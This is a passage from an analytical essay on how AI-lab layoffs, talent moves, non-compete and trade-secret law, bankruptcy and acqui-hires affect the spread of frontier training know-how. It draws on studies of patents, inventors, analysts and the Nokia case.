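The large American technology companies went through a milder version of this. Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft laid off around 70,000 people in 2022 and 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2025). Before mid-2022, about half of tech workers who changed jobs left the industry. By mid-2023, more than 60% did. Education gained the most compared with the boom years, and defence, energy and finance companies also took a larger share.

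Junior staff were the most likely to leave the industry. Their share of moves out of tech was 5.6 percentage points higher than their share of all moves by tech workers. People who stayed in tech tended to join less prestigious companies than those who had switched during the boom, perhaps because the top firms had stopped hiring. If the same thing happened in AI, experienced people would stay in the field, some of them at lesser-known labs, while juniors would leave for other industries.

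However, Revelio Labs counted everyone who changed jobs, including people who had never been at risk of losing theirs. Pay rose by an average of 18.6% for people who stayed in tech and 12% for those who left it, which seems unlikely for displaced workers. The figures also leave out anyone who hadn't found a new job. They show where the industry's workers went during a slump, but are only indirect evidence of where laid-off workers went.

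### Moves and layoffs at AI labs

The best-known people to leave AI labs in 2026 have left voluntarily, mostly for other leading labs. In June, Google lost two of its most prominent researchers in the same week, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

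Newer labs also have trouble keeping people. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left because the role was affecting her health and was soon reported to be rejoining OpenAI. She was the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Meta spent heavily to recruit star researchers, but several soon left, some for OpenAI. Money is one reason researchers move, but researchers also told Axios that they care about computing power and having a say in what a lab builds. Some worry that AI will soon automate much of their work, so they want to use their bargaining power while they have it.

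These moves mostly pass know-how among companies that already have it. An exception came in August, when Jeff Dean left Google to found a start-up with several other top researchers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, helped fund it, according to The Week's *Google* (2026). A new actor thus gained some of the most experienced people in the field from a company that was in no danger of failing.

In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 AI jobs at FAIR, its long-standing research group, and in teams working on products and infrastructure. Press reports at the time said that Meta encouraged those affected to apply for other jobs inside the company. It also gave some of them about a month's paid notice, during which they lost access to its internal systems but could look for work. Some therefore probably moved to other Meta teams. Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR who lost his job, later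 said that he had co-founded a start-up. A few public announcements like his are a poor sample of the 600 people, because those with good news are the most likely to post it.

Layoffs continued in 2026, when Meta eliminated 8,000 jobs during an overhaul of its AI work, according to IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (2026). That total covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how many people with model-training know-how left. Amazon's cuts in July were more relevant to frontier AI because they affected the team that builds its most advanced models, IBTimes UK reported in *Amazon Layoffs Continue* (2026).

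Two months later Amazon was contacting some former employees about coming back to work on AI, machine learning and cloud computing, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Cut 30,000 Jobs But Now It Wants Laid-Off AI Workers Back* (2026). These may not have been the people it cut in July. But while the industry is still growing, a laid-off specialist's old employer may be among the companies trying to hire her.

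So far, rivals have been hiring the most sought-after people directly, while layoffs have fallen on teams that mattered less to the employer's plans. This fits the Swedish and American evidence. But laid-off staff may still know a lot. A company that drops a line of research may lay off excellent people, and a lab two years behind the frontier could learn much from an engineer whom Meta no longer needed.

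### What contracts can stop

Besides non-compete clauses, employers can use garden leave and trade-secret law to slow these moves. An employer using garden leave keeps paying someone who has resigned through a long notice period but gives her no work, so that her knowledge becomes less current. Trade-secret law lets a company sue over confidential information that a former employee took or used.

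Non-competes make people less likely to change employers. The best-known evidence comes from Michigan, which had refused to enforce them since 1905 but repealed that ban in 1985, apparently by accident, when it passed a new competition law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to track when inventors changed employers, and compared Michigan with other states that still didn't enforce the clauses. After the repeal, Michigan inventors' mobility fell by about 8% relative to the others. It fell most for inventors with narrow specialities or with skills tied to their employer.

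Frontier training staff are narrow specialists, the kind of people non-competes restrain most. But non-competes may also drive people to places that don't enforce them. Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found in *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015) that after Michigan began enforcing non-competes, it lost more inventors to states that did not.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have their headquarters, has banned non-competes since 1872. Since 2024, another law has made them unenforceable there even if the employee signed one in another state. Researchers at most American frontier labs can therefore resign and join a competitor immediately. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

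Britain is stricter with departing employees. Business Insider reported in 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some of its staff there and paying them while they waited. AI changes so fast that many of the employer's secrets would be out of date by the time a researcher started her new job, though she would still have her skills.

American labs rely more on shares that staff receive in instalments over several years and lose if they leave early. This works well while the share price is rising. If the company is in trouble, the remaining instalments may be worth little, and staff lose a reason to stay just when rivals start trying to hire them.

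Trade-secret law also applies in California, but it covers less of what people know. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can forbid someone to use or disclose a secret, but it cannot keep her out of a job merely because of what she knows. People can take their general skills to a new employer, including the ability to sense why a training run is failing. A data mixture may count as a secret if the lab took care to protect it, but copying would be as hard to prove as it is under a patent.

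Companies have a better case when someone copies files. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 confidential files before he joined Uber. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245m. AI companies now bring similar cases. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly copying files, then sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. Apple is also suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

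Such suits are unlikely to stop ordinary hiring, but they make it riskier to ask recruits about their old employer's methods. A large company with lawyers may order new staff to bring nothing from their old employer. A small lab might be less careful, or might decide not to hire someone if it could not afford a lawsuit.

### When the employer cannot pay

Most of these restraints weaken when the employer is insolvent. The officials who take over a bankrupt company have little reason to pay researchers on garden leave to protect a business that may soon close. English courts have held since *General Billposting v Atkinson* in 1909 that an employer generally loses the right to enforce a non-compete if it seriously breaches the employment contract, for example by dismissing someone without the notice or pay she is owed. Some American states also protect people who lose their jobs through no fault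 of their own. Massachusetts does not enforce non-competes against laid-off staff, and in Washington state, where Amazon and Microsoft are based, an employer must keep paying laid-off staff their base salary to enforce one.

A non-compete can remain in force after the firm is gone. In some American states an employer can transfer the clause to whoever buys the business, although courts disagree about whether the employee has to consent. A rival could therefore buy a failed lab partly to keep its staff from joining other rivals. This would not work in California, where non-competes are void.

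Trade secrets are more durable, because the law treats them as property. In an American bankruptcy they belong to the estate, the pool of assets that pays the creditors, and a buyer can acquire them along with the computers and the code. The former staff still owe a duty of confidentiality, and the new owner can sue anyone who breaks it. Creditors might welcome a suit against a rich company that had hired the lab's engineers, since a settlement could add money to the estate.

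Trade secret law restrains former employees only if someone is willing to sue and the secrets have stayed secret. A company loses protection if it stops taking reasonable steps to guard them, which could easily happen in its last weeks, when the security team has left and people are copying their work onto personal drives. If no buyer wants a failed lab's methods, its former engineers could probably use them anywhere without a legal challenge.

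## Why some know-how is lost when a firm closes

Even if nobody sues the former employees of a failed lab, they may be unable to repeat their work without their old colleagues, software and records. Economists have estimated how much knowledge is lost this way when a firm closes, mostly by studying inventors and their patents.

### Disk-drive patents after their owners left

Makers of hard disk drives often failed despite having good technology. Smaller drives kept opening new markets, and firms that were slow to enter them lost out, even though the new drives used much the same components. In *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal* (2007), Hoetker and Agarwal chose this industry partly because a failed firm's inventions could still be useful to its rivals. Of the 57 firms they found with at least one disk-drive patent, 40 left the industry between 1977 and 1997. They counted how often other companies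 cited each of the 57 firms' 5,179 patents in every year up to 1999.

Hoetker and Agarwal found that after a firm left the industry, other companies cited its patents 18% to 40% less often than survivors' patents of the same age, depending on that age. This gap lasted until the patents were about 11 years old and then faded. Before the firm left, other companies had cited its patents about as often as survivors' patents. The study compared patents of the same age because citations typically peak about four years after the application and then decline, even if the firm survives.

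Some of the gap came from other differences between the firms. Hoetker and Agarwal adjusted for the owner and for the patent's age and year, and estimated that an average patent received 0.05 fewer citations a year after its owner's exit, a drop of about 9%. So other companies went on using most of what the failed firms had published. Prairietek made disk drives for five years, but one of its patents received 106 citations in the eight years after the company left the industry.

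The evidence that a firm's exit reduced citations to its average patent is weaker than the headline result suggests. In a simpler version of the model, the loss was about 6%, and it was statistically significant only because Hoetker and Agarwal used a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. The fuller model gives clearer evidence that exit mattered, but it also implies that exit increased citations in a patent's first three years. They disregarded those years because a new patent application is usually still secret, so the citations probably came from patent examiners.

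### Why big teams' inventions suffered most

While a firm was active, each additional inventor on a patent was associated with 3.4% more citations a year, but after the firm left, each was associated with 1.6% fewer. A patent with six inventors would therefore get about 18% more citations than a similar one-inventor patent before the exit, and about 8% fewer after it.

Citations did not rise after a disk-drive firm closed, even though all its engineers were then available to hire. Engineers did move between firms, and designers in the industry said that "workers remain the same, they just shift periodically from company to company". So a large team's idea may not spread more, even though the closure releases more people who can take it elsewhere.

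Hoetker and Agarwal explain this by treating an operating firm as a template, a working example that others can study. Rivals can see which projects it continues, which it drops and which inventions it turns into products, and they can talk to its engineers about problems they have run into. This helps most with inventions that are hard to understand from the patent alone. Large teams' inventions are often hard to understand this way because they depend on how the members worked together, and no single member may understand the whole invention.

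Other results fit this account. Patents lost more if they built on the firm's own earlier inventions. They also lost about 5% more for each year the firm had been in the industry when it applied for them, perhaps because older firms have more established ways of working that outsiders can't see. The researchers did not track where the engineers went, so they could not tell how much of the loss came from the missing template and how much from the scattering of the team.

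An AI lab that failed today would probably be young, which should limit the loss, but a very large team would have built its models. Rivals can also learn from a lab while it is running by testing its models and reading its publications. If it shuts down, they can no longer learn from new work.

### Other reasons for the fall

Citations to a closed firm's patents might have fallen because its technology became outdated at about the time it closed, or because rivals took its failure as a sign that its ideas were bad. Poor technology alone would have kept citations low before the exit too, but they were not low then. Even IBM, which had pioneered the modern disk drive, left the business in 2002. A loss of reputation is harder to rule out, but it should have affected all of a firm's patents about equally, whereas patents with more inventors lost more citations.

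Citations to a closed company's patents may also fall because companies cite a patent partly to protect themselves against its owner, and a defunct owner can't sue. Hoetker and Agarwal tested this with diversified companies that had stopped making disk drives but stayed in business and could still defend their patents. Citations to those patents fell too, by about 9% in the simpler model. The researchers concede that reputation and lawsuits may explain part of the average drop, but think they cannot explain why the drop varied so much with the type of patent.

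Hoetker and Agarwal also left out firms that other companies had acquired, so their 9% estimate applies to firms whose disk-drive work ended. Their data came only from patents, which don't cover most training know-how, and they suspect that a firm's closure does more damage to unwritten knowledge. Their estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a frontier lab.

### What people lose with their colleagues

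Two engineers who have worked together for years know each other's strengths and can divide up a problem quickly. Economists call this team-specific capital. It is useful only while the two keep working together, so an engineer can lose it even if she finds a good new job.

In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) measured what inventors lose when a partnership ends by chance. They used US tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, then compared these inventors' former partners with the partners of similar inventors who were still alive. Eight years after the death, the deceased inventors' partners earned 4% less than the comparison group, and their citation-weighted patent count was 15% lower.

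The researchers found that disruption at the dead inventor's company could not explain the loss, because colleagues who had never invented anything with that person did not suffer a similar one. The loss was largest for close collaborators. It also seemed to come from experience the partners had built up over several projects, since a lucky match between two people would have been just as valuable at the start. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* found a similar pattern among doctors in two heart procedures. Fewer patients died when the doctor performing the procedure had worked more with the doctors providing the rest of the care. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience cut deaths within 30 days by 10% to 14%.

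A company that stays open can often make up for the loss of one person. *Filling the Gap* examined how 845 unexpected deaths of inventors in Germany affected their collaborators. Those who lost a collaborator at another organisation filed 8% fewer patents over the next eight years. Those who lost one at their own organisation filed about as many as before, because their employer could draw on its records, reassign staff or hire a replacement. Patenting did fall at companies that were bad at hiring and at preserving knowledge, and even good ones struggled to replace a top performer.

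When a lab closes, no employer is left to supply the missing know-how. The records may be inaccessible, and the other team members are looking for work too.

Even so, studies of deaths probably overstate how much know-how is lost when a firm closes, because people who lose their jobs can still talk to each other. *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity* (Sharoni, 2023) looked at US inventors whose former partner had moved to another location. They applied for about 9% more patents a year than a comparison group, and citations to their work rose by almost 15%. The share with a collaborator in the partner's new location rose from 4.4% to 19.6%, or to 11.3% excluding the partner who moved.

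This is good evidence that separated colleagues can help each other, but less relevant to an AI lab closing. Some of the inventors Sharoni studied moved within the same company, and the people they left behind had not necessarily lost their jobs. Former colleagues at competing AI labs can still meet socially, but their employers would not let them train a model together.

### Bankruptcy and teams

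*Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2024) follows inventors at US companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1980 and 2015. In the year of the filing and the year after, an inventor was about 20 percentage points less likely than before to be working with at least three-quarters of her partners from four years earlier. By the second year, inventors were forming new teams as stable as the old ones had been.

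When a company went bankrupt, inventors who had relied more on colleagues took longer to recover than others at the same company. Output fell by 6% more for inventors who had produced all their patents there with colleagues than for those who had produced none that way, and citations per patent fell by 10% more. Most of this extra loss faded after about five years. The team inventors were also 12 percentage points less likely to still be patenting two years after the bankruptcy filing. They had been slightly more productive than the others before the bankruptcy, so the loss probably doesn't mean that weaker inventors had been relying on stronger ones.

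The loss depended heavily on what happened to the bankrupt company. If it was liquidated, inventors were about 30 percentage points less likely to keep most of their team than after other bankruptcies, and the extra loss for team inventors was roughly double the average. The extra loss disappeared if another industrial company bought it. Purchases by financial firms, such as private equity funds, had no clear benefit.

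This is the best evidence that buying a failing firm preserves knowledge that would be lost if its staff scattered. It isn't conclusive, because industrial buyers may have picked the firms whose teams were most worth keeping.

Some teams stayed together even though no company bought them. Baghai and colleagues found that inventors who had worked closely together were more likely to join the same new employer, especially if their joint patents were highly cited. Strict enforcement of non-competes made this less likely. California generally doesn't enforce them, so teams from labs there should find it easier to stay together.

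### Star analysts who moved

The best-known research on portability, the share of a person's or team's usefulness that survives a change of employer, concerns Wall Street. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars who changed banks usually did worse afterwards, even though an analyst's main tools are industry knowledge and contacts, which seem usable anywhere. The groups they joined also worked less well.

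*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that when star analysts changed banks, their performance dropped immediately, on average, and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was largest for those who moved alone and those who went to a bank with weaker capabilities. Stars who moved between equally capable banks recovered after two years. Those who brought teammates or moved to a stronger bank showed no significant decline.

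A bank that hires a whole team may also give it more money and support, so keeping the team together may not be the only reason such moves went well. The usual measure of a star analyst was a magazine's poll of investors, which partly reflects the reputation of the analyst's bank.

If AI researchers are similar, they would lose the most by going alone to a weaker lab, which is the kind of move that would spread frontier know-how to a new actor. The new lab could still gain a lot, because an engineer working well below her best may know far more about large training runs than anyone else there. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that firms learned more from recruits whose expertise was far from their own.

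### A training run as a team's work

Training a frontier model takes much more teamwork than writing a report on a company's shares. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI named separate leads for data, training speed, hardware faults and keeping the run stable, and listed others under "training run babysitting". Meta named more than 500 contributors to Llama 3. By comparison, the average disk-drive patent had two or three inventors, and none had more than 20.

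Suppose an engineer who handled hardware faults at a lab that closed joins a start-up. She knows which faults to look for and can probably write a new program to detect some of them, but her old program relied on years of records from the lab's own chips. When the error of the start-up's model suddenly jumps, she may be able to rule out a broken chip, but the colleague who would have recognised a problem with the data now works somewhere else. The start-up can fill these gaps by hiring or by trial and error, which is expensive on thousands of chips.

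Some of what an employee knows would survive a move to another firm almost intact, including simple fixes like the one Google used on PaLM and warnings that a particular method fails on large models. A lab's closure should therefore damage its ability to run a large project smoothly more than its stock of individual ideas.

A new team can also rebuild that ability. The bankruptcy study suggests that inventors settle into new teams within about two years but take up to five to regain their old productivity. Several generations of AI models can appear in five years, so by the time a scattered team fully recovers, its knowledge could be past its most valuable period. But the core group doesn't have to be very large. Inflection AI had about 70 employees in early 2024, when it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4.

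### Acqui-hires in AI

An acqui-hire can move a group of that size in one deal. In the main AI cases of 2024 and 2025, a large company hired a start-up's leaders and researchers and paid to license its technology, while the start-up continued to exist. The licence fee gave the start-up's investors a return, and the structure made competition authorities less likely to treat the deal as a takeover. The details below come from company announcements and press reports at the time.

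| Start-up | Who moved | Reported cost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Two of three founders and most of the staff, to Microsoft | About $650m | A company selling AI services to businesses |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff, to Google | About $2.7bn | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers, to Google | About $2.4bn | The coding product and most of the staff, which the start-up Cognition bought days later |

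The Inflection deal came closest to moving a whole team. Britain's competition authority reviewed it as a merger because Microsoft had taken on almost all of the team along with its know-how, and then cleared it. Of the three deals, it is also the best example of know-how reaching a company that needed it, because Microsoft had relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. Microsoft put Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in charge of a new AI division, and in August 2025 the division released MAI-1-preview, which it described as its first large model trained entirely in-house. That was 17 months after the deal, though Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had also limited what it could build on its own.

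Google had less to learn from Character.AI, whose founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google. Google mostly hired the people who trained Character.AI's models. Soon afterwards, Character.AI stopped building its own large models and used ones that other companies had released. Its interim chief executive said training cost too much, but the company had also just lost the people who knew how to train them. Most of its staff stayed and kept running its chatbot service, but the company declared bankruptcy in October 2026.

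Windsurf's staff were split between Google and Cognition. OpenAI had planned to acquire the whole company for about $3bn, but the deal fell through. Google then hired the leaders and some of the researchers, while Cognition, a much smaller company that makes an AI coding agent, got the product, the customers and most of the employees. Within weeks, Cognition laid off about 30 of them and offered the rest money to leave. Windsurf had trained some coding models of its own, but it was never a frontier lab, so the case is better evidence of how deals divide a team than of how frontier know-how spreads.

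A team that moves to a new employer together may still break up. J. Daniel Kim of the Wharton School found in *Predictable Exodus* (2018) that 33% of workers who joined a company when it bought their start-up left within a year, compared with 12% of its regular hires. Many of the acquired workers had chosen to work at a start-up and did not want to work for a large company. Shazeer stayed at Google for almost two years before leaving for OpenAI.

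All three start-ups found buyers while investors were investing heavily in AI. In a shakeout, several labs might be for sale at once, and fewer companies could afford to hire a whole team. Of the 526 corporate bankruptcies whose outcomes Baghai and colleagues could trace, 178 ended in liquidation and 91 in a sale to an industrial company.

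## What a hiring firm needs to use the know-how

A company that hires one engineer from a failed lab gets her skills and her memory, and has to supply everything else itself. It needs absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use knowledge from outside. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who made the term popular in 1990, argued that this depends mostly on what a firm's staff already know about the subject, so a firm builds it by doing its own research. The company also needs complementary assets, the other things that make know-how useful, such as computing power, data, money and colleagues. David Teece's best-known example, from 1986, was the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner but had little experience of selling complicated equipment to American hospitals and servicing it there. Within about eight years it had lost the market to General Electric and others, and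 left the business.

The cleanest tests of how much these things matter come from mass layoffs and closures, which the hiring firms did not plan.

### Small firms near the dot-com layoffs

The dot-com crash put many technology workers out of work in a few places at once. In *Thy Bust, My Boom*, Bai, Li and Ma used US Census records to study what happened to other companies nearby. They defined a mass layoff as a high-tech firm with more than 50 staff cutting its workforce in a commuting zone (an area where people both live and work) by at least 30% in one year between 2001 and 2004. They compared non-tech firms in zones that had a mass layoff with firms of similar size, age and industry in zones that had none.

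Within three years, employment at the firms near a layoff had risen by 2.5% relative to the comparison firms. Before the layoffs, employment in the two groups had followed similar paths. Growth was clearest at firms with up to 50 staff and at firms less than three years old, which could seldom have outbid technology companies during the boom. Finance companies also hired many of the displaced workers but did not grow faster than the comparison firms, perhaps because they could afford such people all along.

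Hiring did not help all the small firms equally:

| Change relative to comparison firms | Fewer than 10 staff | 11 to 50 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, over three years | +2.1% | +3.4% |
| Spending on new equipment, over three years | −11.4% | +28.3% |
| Revenue, average over nine years | −3.6% | +20.5% |
| Revenue per worker, average over nine years | −9.9% | +15.9% |

Among firms with 11 to 50 staff, the revenue gain grew from about 17% in the first few years to about 35% in years seven to nine. The smallest firms' revenue loss is less certain because it disappeared when Bai and colleagues used firms' revenue ranks instead of the amounts, although revenue per worker still fell.

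Bai and colleagues' explanation is that the larger of these firms bought the equipment and software their new staff knew how to use, while the smallest could not afford to. They also estimated each recruit's general skill from how much the recruit had earned compared with others at the same employers, and counted the recruit's years in high-tech industries. By either measure, firms that hired more skilled people did better than firms that hired less skilled people or nobody, even among the smallest firms. As in other studies of hiring, though, well-run firms may be better at both recruiting and investing.

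Hiring a few skilled people also doesn't easily explain some of the numbers. The researchers calculate that the 2.5% rise comes to about a million jobs, but the American IT sector lost only about 400,000 jobs between 2001 and 2004. Displaced technology workers probably filled a minority of the new posts, so either they helped their employers grow enough to hire others, or these areas were doing better for another reason. And a firm of 30 people that grew by 3.4% took on one extra person, who would have to be exceptionally productive to raise revenue by a fifth.

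Part of the answer may be that some of the "small firms" were not small. Bai and colleagues sorted firms by how many staff they had in one commuting zone, so the local branch of a national chain could count as a firm with 30 staff. The average firm in their investment data spent $85m a year on buildings and equipment. The revenue result held when they divided each company's revenue among its locations in proportion to staff, but a branch can still draw on its parent's money and experts.

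The people who moved to non-tech firms were also younger, less educated and lower paid than those who stayed at the technology companies. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary technology workers are worth more to an employer that can also invest, but weaker evidence about elite researchers. A shop that hired a web developer in 2002 needed a few servers and some software, which it could buy with a bank loan, but a firm with 30 staff would need outside investors to pay for a frontier training run.

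### Firms that already employed a former colleague

Absorptive capacity is harder to observe than spending on equipment, but one sign of it is that someone at the firm already knows the displaced person and her work. In *Inventors' Coworker Networks and Innovation*, Di Addario, Feng and Serafinelli (2025) studied this in north-eastern and central Italy, a region with many small specialist manufacturers. They linked European patents to social security records from 1987 to 2008, and called a firm "connected" to an inventor if one of its employees had worked with that inventor in the previous five years. They then examined what happened when the inventor's workplace closed.

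The study excludes any closure after which half or more of the staff moved to a single firm, since this was probably a merger or a spin-off. It therefore covers people who scattered. Almost 450 inventors lost their jobs in the remaining closures, and 633 firms had a connection to at least one of them.

In the year of the closure, every 100 connected firms hired four or five more connected inventors than they otherwise would have. Their hiring of unconnected inventors didn't change, so they were not simply expanding. Over five years, every 100 connected firms also filed nine or ten more patent applications a year. In an earlier draft, Di Addario and colleagues compared their figures with other research on hiring and suggested that connections matter more for inventors than for workers in general.

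To estimate what one hire was worth, Di Addario and colleagues used the closures as an instrument, an outside event that changes whom a firm hires but should not affect its patents in any other way. The calculation is roughly:

effect of one hire = (change in patents after a closure) ÷ (change in hiring after a closure)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that closures lead 20 extra firms out of every 100 to hire an inventor, and that the 100 firms then file 12 more patent applications a year between them. If the closures helped only by making those hires possible, each hire led to 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6, extra applications a year. In a simple comparison, a hire might look useful only because the firm made it when it was already about to have a good idea. Using closures avoids this problem because the hiring firm doesn't control when another firm's factory closes.

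The study estimated that the hiring firm filed 0.6 extra patent applications a year for five years, nearly twice what the average patenting firm in the sample filed in total. More than half of the gain, 0.355 applications a year, came from patents that did not name the new recruit, so her colleagues had become more inventive too. Singh and Agrawal found that much of the benefit of hiring an inventor stayed with her and a few close colleagues, but they counted who used her old ideas. A newcomer can help colleagues with their own inventions without any of them building on her earlier patents.

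The estimate assumes that closures have no other effect on connected firms, but a closure might, for instance, help them by removing a competitor. Di Addario and colleagues checked this by looking at firms in the same area and industry as a connected firm but with no link to the displaced inventor, and found no significant change in their patents. This makes an effect through competition less likely, but the inventor's colleagues also lose their jobs in a closure, and a connected firm may hire technicians and designers through the same friend. The estimate would then include their work in the inventor's contribution. The raw figures suggest this may be happening. If four or five extra hires led to nine or ten extra applications a year, each hire added about two, more than three times the main estimate. Hires in later years might explain the difference.

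Closures are also only a moderately strong instrument for hiring, with scores of 12 to 14 on the usual statistical test, where the conventional minimum is 10.

If AI labs are like these manufacturers, the first person a new lab hires from a frontier lab brings more than her own skills. She can tell her employer which of her former colleagues are good, explain the job to them, and understand what they say when they arrive. A lab without such a person has to judge candidates from interviews and publications, and many of them have published little for years. If a frontier lab closed, its staff would therefore be most useful to employers that already had some of its alumni, many of which are other frontier labs.

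### Which colleagues learn

*Creative Destruction?*, an unpublished study of American inventors, matched LinkedIn job histories to patents to follow inventors whose firm hired someone displaced by a mass layoff. These existing inventors' patents and citations rose substantially. The gains came quickly and lasted several years, but went mainly to inventors who had been less productive before. The most productive gained little, and some did slightly worse.

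This is probably consistent with the idea that people need prior knowledge to learn from a newcomer, because even the less productive ones were inventors and could follow what a new colleague told them. They had more left to learn. Some of the difference could also be chance, since people who have had a few poor years often do better afterwards whoever joins the team. The size of this problem depends on how closely the comparison group matched the less productive inventors.

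The finding fits what Song and colleagues found about chip engineers. In AI, a group that has trained a few mid-sized models would be well placed to learn from a displaced researcher, while a group that has never trained one might not know what to ask.

### The Nokia finding that did not last

Nokia's retreat from phones is the closest case to the closure of a frontier lab, and the same team of researchers reached two different conclusions about it. In their 2021 working paper, Ali-Yrkkö and colleagues compared 1,214 Finnish firms that hired their first former Nokia employee between 2004 and 2015 with about 40,000 similar firms that hired other people. The average firm in the first group hired about two former Nokia employees. The researchers estimated that this raised its value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) by about 5% and its operating profit by 8%. When they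 counted the recruits' years at Nokia instead of the number of recruits, the gains were about 10% and 14%.

Firms that hired from Nokia showed no clear gain in output per worker. This is some evidence against the know-how explanation, because a firm that has learned something valuable ought to produce more per employee, whereas a firm that is simply growing will sell more and hire more people. The effect on value added was also largest in the year a firm first hired someone from Nokia, which left very little time to learn from that person. Some firms were probably already growing and hired Nokia staff because they were available.

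The comparison firms also differed from the hiring firms in ways that matching reduced but did not remove. After matching, the firms that hired from Nokia had an average of 55 workers, compared with 33 for the others. About 21% of the hiring firms sold information technology services, compared with 5% of the others, and 90% operated in the same region as Nokia, compared with 67%. The researchers adjusted for such differences in the second stage of their analysis, but a software company in Helsinki in 2012 had prospects that a rural wholesaler lacked, regardless of whom it hired.

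Another result is odd if the recruits' knowledge caused the gains. Ali-Yrkkö and colleagues split recruits' experience at Nokia into years up to 2008, when the company led the world, and years from 2009, when it was in decline. The later years were associated with large gains at the new employer. The earlier years brought no clear benefit and were associated with slightly lower employment. The researchers suggested that Nokia might have remained a good place to learn even as its strategy failed. A simpler possibility is that years at Nokia after 2008 mostly reflect when a person left, so the estimate includes the effects of whatever else was happening to firms that hired at that time.

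In the version published in the *Journal of Technology Transfer* in 2024, Ali-Yrkkö and colleagues reversed their conclusion. They found no strong evidence that former Nokia workers had raised their new employers' employment, value added or sales, and even less evidence that they had raised output per worker. The abstract describes the same event and two-stage method but gives no reason for the change in results. The most likely reason is a different choice of comparison firms or measure of exposure to Nokia, because the team had warned in 2021 that its estimates varied with both.

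The later conclusion deserves more weight, because the same people revised their own finding downwards and the earlier results had the weaknesses described above. But it doesn't show that the know-how was worthless. The original 5% estimate had a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way, so a study of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the 0.35% of output that Stoyanov and Zubanov found in Denmark.

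Finnish firms may also have lacked what they needed to use the knowledge. Unlike Nokia, none of them had the factories, suppliers and brand to sell hundreds of millions of phones. Ali-Yrkkö and colleagues did not test this explanation. If a dominant AI lab failed in a country with no other large lab, the result could be the same.

### Chips, data and colleagues at an AI lab

A training team needs computing power more than any other asset. Meta reported that the final training run of its largest Llama 3 model, in 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 80 days on 16,000 chips. The same engineers would have needed three and a half years with 1,000 chips, and almost twelve years with the 300 that Princeton University bought for its language-model researchers that year.

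The final training run is also only part of the cost, because a lab has to test many ideas first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5bn on computing for research and training in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. A researcher used to testing ten ideas a week may be able to test only one a month at a poorer employer, and so may lose some of the skill she was hired for.

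This also affects which labs can outbid others for a researcher. If she knows how to train the same model with 20% less computing power, she is worth $200m a year to a lab that spends $1bn a year on training, but only $200,000, less than her salary, to one that spends $1m. Even know-how that saves chips is therefore most valuable to the labs with the most chips, and in normal times they will hire her. Smaller labs get their chance when the large ones have stopped hiring, which is how the small firms in Bai and colleagues' study got theirs.

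The large labs could also hire people mainly to keep them from others. In Akcigit and Goldschlag's model in *Where Have All the Creative Talents Gone?*, an inventor can take her idea to a newcomer, which would use it to displace the leading firm. So the leading firm has a reason to pay her more than the newcomer can and leave the idea unused. In AI, this seems most likely for ideas that would make a lab's existing products or data centres less valuable. A lab short of good researchers, however, has a strong reason to put a recruit to work.

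Among employers not yet at the frontier, large technology companies are the best placed to use displaced staff. The clearest case is Microsoft, which already had data centres, engineers and money when it took on most of Inflection's team, and then trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 chips. China's leading labs have strong researchers and plenty of data, but less computing power than their American rivals. A new lab can rent chips, but only if investors pay. Even Inflection, with its small staff, had raised $1.3bn in 2023 and was building a cluster of 22,000 chips.

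Data is harder to judge because it comes in several kinds. Anyone can collect text from the web, and an experienced recruit will know how to clean it. But she cannot bring the records of how millions of people use a chatbot, or the thousands of graded tasks that a lab has built for reinforcement learning. She may remember which kinds of task worked, and a new employer with enough engineers could then build its own. Building them takes months, but that is much quicker than finding out which ones to build.

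The experience of Bloomberg, the financial information company, shows how far an outsider can get with good data and a modest number of chips. In 2023 nine researchers described BloombergGPT, a language model they had trained partly on the company's archive of financial documents, using 512 chips. They abandoned two attempts after the model stopped improving, and published an unusually frank account of trying to find out why. Someone who had seen those problems before might have saved them weeks. But within months, other researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, did better on several similar tasks. Hiring a frontier engineer would have made Bloomberg's training run smoother, but would not have given the company the computing power to keep up with OpenAI.

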